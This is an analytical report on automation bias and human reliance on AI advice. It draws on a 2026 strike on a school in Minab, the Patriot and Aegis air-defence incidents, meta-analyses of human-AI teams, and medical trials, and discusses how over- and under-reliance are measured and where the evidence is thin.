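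Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from or explain the uncertainty. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Her view is plausible and fits the experiments in which people followed fluent but wrong answers. To confirm it, someone would have to compare how often reports written with and without AI turn out to be false.

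It also matters why officials took a second look. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a routine safeguard worked, though alarmingly late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome was largely luck. Officials might never have re-examined a mistaken report that led to no operation, so such errors could be common in reports that nobody acts on.

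### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, in late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed, and other reports put the total death toll above 150. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The school stood in a former Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and the American target database still listed it as military.

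Accounts of AI's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for planning strikes. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that the military's AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. Keating, writing more than six months later, still treated Maven's role as an open question.

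There is more agreement that the data were out of date. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old images. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

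The analyst's note resembles the unshared facts in hidden-profile experiments, where a group chooses wrongly because only one member knows something important. In those experiments, that member can mention the fact during the discussion. But here the analyst was not in the room, and had recorded the information where the people choosing targets would not see it. Better discussion would not have helped unless somebody had thought to search the other system.

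Planners may still have over-relied on the database. Albergotti describes a review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, where people would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if they had noticed an anomaly. But without that comparison, they had little reason to suspect one. If they missed an anomaly for this reason, it was an omission error. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

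Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for automatically searching outside sources, but an AI system that reads only the official database would repeat the old entry and might make it look newly confirmed. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the strike so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This will help only where Maven can access information that contradicts the entry.

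AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets, the risk that Shereshevsky described. A half-hour check of each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people each working two twelve-hour shifts. That seems feasible for a large military, but the reviewers need the right training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. If the strike plan left reviewers too little time, neither a different AI system nor training the reviewers to be more sceptical would have solved the problem.

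### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

Much older automated systems show how an organisation can influence people's reliance on automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and guide missiles to intercept them. In their most automatic modes, both can fire without a human decision, but a person can stop them.

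| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors help to identify each aircraft |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Emphasis on the crew's responsibility and on equipment failures |
| Disaster | Misclassified two coalition aircraft in 2003, with three deaths | Ship shot down an airliner in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |
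| System's reading | Wrong | Right |

The Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so operators' excessive trust in Patriot could have played a part in only the other two. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that such a system, when operated by badly trained staff, "is de facto a fully automated system".

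The Army had encouraged this behaviour. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it. An official review in 2005 criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission, and attributed the incidents to a series of human and technical failures. Blaming the incidents entirely on individual operators' bias would be unfair.

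A rule that works against missiles may be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. If a system misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, the expected number of such mistakes is 0.01 for 100 friendly flights, but two for 20,000. An army therefore has to reconsider its default mode whenever the mix of aircraft changes, even if the system and its operators are as accurate as before.

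The Navy made the opposite error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

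Judged by its outcome, this was under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", so the crew may have misread the display under fire without distrusting Aegis. If so, a clearer display, or a colleague whose only job was to read the altitude aloud, would have helped more than teaching crews to trust Aegis more.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias towards the machine or towards the human into their procedures, and that neither bias removes the risk. It is hard to dispute that the risk remains. The claim about procedures is plausible, but two systems and a few disasters can't show how much difference the procedures made. The incidents were 15 years apart, one service was on land and the other at sea, and nobody can compare error rates without knowing how many aircraft each system classified correctly. The West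 Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, perhaps partly because of their education, but the Patriot case suggests that military training can also teach people to trust a system too much.

The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster and can't show how the Vincennes crew had learned to use Aegis. Its warnings about equipment may not make crews cautious, either. The manual warns that the device that signals an aircraft to identify itself may malfunction, and advises sending other aircraft to look. But if time is short and the correct reply still hasn't come, the manual says the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy.

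## Reviews of the evidence and where it is thin

Unlike incident reports, reviews that pool many experiments can estimate average effects. The largest compare people helped by an AI with people alone and with the AI alone.

### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. The results are in Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size:

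g = (average with AI − average for comparison) / standard deviation of scores

The full formula for g also includes a correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the combination of people and AI had a g of 0.64, which is a gain of 6.4 points if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, the combination had a g of −0.23, a loss of 2.3 points. AI therefore helped people on average, but an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

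The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination when people and AI are about equally good, because whichever scored higher may have done so by chance. The averages also hide large differences between experiments.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |
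| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

Two tasks from one study illustrate the first two rows. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

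The loss in the second row is a sign of under-reliance. People who accept every answer are as accurate as the AI, so over-reliance cannot make them less accurate than it. They do worse than the AI only if the right answers they reject outnumber the wrong ones they correct. They may also accept mistakes they could have caught, but that only means missing a chance to do better than the AI.

The advantage for creating content is less certain, because it rests on 34 results and its 95 per cent interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48), although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. An intelligence analyst does both when she judges what a ship is carrying and then writes the report. Better writing can do harm as well as good if the judgement is wrong, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

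A newer review by the same team found a similar pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the figures. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Combination compared with | 2024 review (95% interval) | 2026 review (95% interval) |
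|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so these figures do not show that combinations have got worse. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer review measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

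Explanations made no significant difference in the first review, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the second. The second review tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so that association could be due to chance. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing agent from a different company's model family agreed with 83 per cent of their decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers.

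### What reviews conclude about automation bias

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with help from over 100 experts, that people show automation bias "in some contexts". Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also write that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. One of their main examples is the experiment on emissions figures, in which workers accepted more wrong figures when correcting them took extra effort.

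This cautious judgement is compatible with the signs of under-reliance in the pooled experiments, because automation bias causes harm when the machine is wrong, while a pooled average also includes the cases where it is right.

Medical reviews contain evidence of both problems. Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026), a blog, summarises an older review of 74 studies in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If that increase is relative, a risk of 30 per cent would rise to about 38 per cent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. This does not show how common over-reliance is, because researchers can detect it only if the AI sometimes gives wrong advice.

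Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found the strongest evidence of benefit in tasks where doctors look for something specific. In one randomised trial, AI help during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, although the model alone scored 92. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from relying on AI weaker, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. A single author chose the review's studies, so the selection may be uneven.

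### How the measure changes the answer

Suppose three analysts each judge the same 100 ships, and the system gets 80 of them right. Each analyst answers first, then sees the system's answer and can switch.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the system's | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong at first, switched to right advice | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 20 |
| Right at first, switched to wrong advice | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
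| **Agreement:** final answers that match the system's | **85%** | 80% | 79% |
| **Switching:** disagreements in which the analyst switched | 25% | **50%** | 30% |
| **Harm:** right answers given up for wrong advice | 10% | 20% | **50%** |

A researcher who measured agreement would call A the most reliant, although A changed the fewest answers. One who measured switching would choose B, but nearly all of B's switches were improvements. Wrong advice harmed C most, and C was slightly less accurate with the system than without it (69 per cent compared with 70).

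Ignoring first answers would also exaggerate A's over-reliance. A's final answers matched 11 of the system's 20 wrong answers (55 per cent), but A had made 10 of those mistakes before seeing any advice.

Weight of advice can produce yet another ranking. Suppose the system estimates a 90 per cent chance that the ship is carrying weapons parts. An analyst who moves from 10 to 42 per cent has a weight of 0.4 but still thinks the ship is probably not carrying them, while an analyst who moves from 45 to 54 per cent has a weight of only 0.2 but changes her verdict.

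Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Many experiments used several measures. Because researchers measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance, they will naturally find more of it.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real data. It reanalyses four medical studies with a reported total of 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, although the four samples it describes add up to 314 people. The clinicians examined videos from inside the gut, X-rays of the spine, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or MRI scans of the knee, and answered alone before seeing the AI's advice.

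| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | **81%** | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers changed to match the AI's | 7% | **19%** | 10% | 3% |
| Automation bias score | 0.21 | 0.19 | **0.30** | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring score | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | **6.94** |

The automation bias score compares the odds that clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds that they kept it. It is below 1 in every study, so clinicians kept their correct answers more often than not. The self-anchoring score compares the odds that clinicians who were wrong at first rejected correct advice with the odds that they accepted it, so a score above 1 means they rejected it more often. The radiologists who read the MRI scans matched the AI in 71 per cent of cases, but mostly because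 they already agreed with it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice about seven times as often as they accepted it.

The X-ray column covers only seven people and 12 images. Endoscopy supplied most of the decisions, so any total for all four studies mainly describes endoscopy. Campagner and colleagues also propose a measure called "appropriate influence", on which the radiologists scored well below chance. The low score may be partly an artefact of the formula. When a clinician and the AI are both right, the formula gives credit only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a radiologist who was already certain gets none. It also assumes that confidence would rise half the time by chance.

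Peh and colleagues also want to test whether people know which decisions are theirs to make and which belong to someone else. None of these measures covers that skill. An analyst could handle every piece of advice well and still let a system make a decision that belonged to her commander.

### From an experiment's error rate to a real one

Experimenters often make the advice wrong in half the cases because mistakes are otherwise too rare to study. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a participant who judges 40 cases has a 45 per cent chance of never seeing a mistake. But the error rate from such an experiment does not apply to a system that is rarely wrong.

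Suppose people in the experiment accept 40 per cent of wrong advice and reject 10 per cent of right advice. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases, first in the experiment and then with a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| Per 1,000 cases | Half the advice wrong | 2% wrong, same behaviour | 2% wrong, more trusting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice given | 500 | 20 | 20 |
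| Wrong advice accepted | 200 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
| Right advice rejected | 50 (10%) | 98 (10%) | 10 (1%) |

If people behaved the same way with the better system, accepted mistakes would fall from 20 per cent of cases to 0.8 per cent. In the experiment, people accepted wrong advice four times as often as they rejected right advice. With the better system, they would reject right advice about twelve times as often as they accepted wrong advice.

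People would probably behave differently, though. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has reason to be wary, but may stop checking if only one case in fifty is wrong, as in the last column. The few remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. An experiment with many errors can show whether a warning or a different display changes behaviour under those conditions, but we cannot simply assume that its error rate or acceptance rate would be the same in an office.

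*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at different error rates, the AI would raise accuracy by 4.3 points if it were wrong half the time and by 13.0 points if it were wrong 2 per cent of the time.

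A trial in normal working conditions avoids the problem because the system makes mistakes at its usual rate. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The trial measured the overall benefit, which a hospital most needs to know, but these results do not show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. An agency that inspects a few hundred ships a year could not run a trial of this size.

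### The gaps

Only one experiment, with 92 groups, found that groups follow AI more than individuals do, and a smaller experiment with logic puzzles suggested the opposite. There is even less evidence on whether a team should see the AI's answer before or after its discussion. The 2026 study of 391 discussions shows that large experiments with groups are feasible, but it did not measure whether people reached the right answer.

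Most experiments used novices, so it is uncertain how much working analysts over-rely on AI and how much any remedy would help. Two studies from 2026 have begun to fill this gap, one with West Point cadets and one with Israeli military personnel, but neither tested analysts working through an intelligence file.

**Questions without a known answer.** Researchers must know the right answer to classify a decision as over-reliance or under-reliance. This limits experiments to questions that somebody can settle, and those may also be the questions on which people can most easily check the AI. Conclusions about how people learn from a system's mistakes are especially doubtful for intelligence work. The 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues addressed part of this by withholding the right answers from some students. Researchers can also wait for the answer, as the Swedish trial did by counting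 cancers that appeared between screenings. An agency could similarly score forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Most of the experiments lasted one session, so they can't show whether people become better at using a system over months, become complacent or lose their own skills. The 2026 experiment with pathologists had two sessions two weeks apart, but only one involved AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by 6 per cent after three months of AI support. In what appears to be the same study, Sánchez reports that unassisted detection of adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The study compared doctors before and after AI arrived, so other changes may have contributed.

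Many experiments used a simulated AI, including three of Campagner and colleagues' four studies. Researchers choose the mistakes a simulated AI makes, and these may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. This makes estimates of how much people over-rely on current models less reliable. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues helps by excluding simulated systems and adding new experiments as they appear, but it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it will usually lag behind the newest models.

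The usual experiment cannot measure omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, since the system gives advice on every case. The clearest evidence on these errors still comes from Skitka's simulated flights in the 1990s, and Bengio and colleagues also rely on research on older kinds of automation. The pooled experiments may therefore leave out much of the harm from over-reliance, which weakens the case that under-reliance is the more harmful error. Sánchez's review includes evidence that people reading breast scans became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. Similar experiments could test analysts who use AI to choose which of 200 ships to examine.

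Much of what researchers know about confidence scores and explanations comes from systems that give a label and cannot answer questions. Jones and colleagues began to test conversations with a language model in 2026, but they instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer. An experiment closer to office work would use an ordinary assistant that makes its own mistakes and let analysts question it for as long as they normally do.
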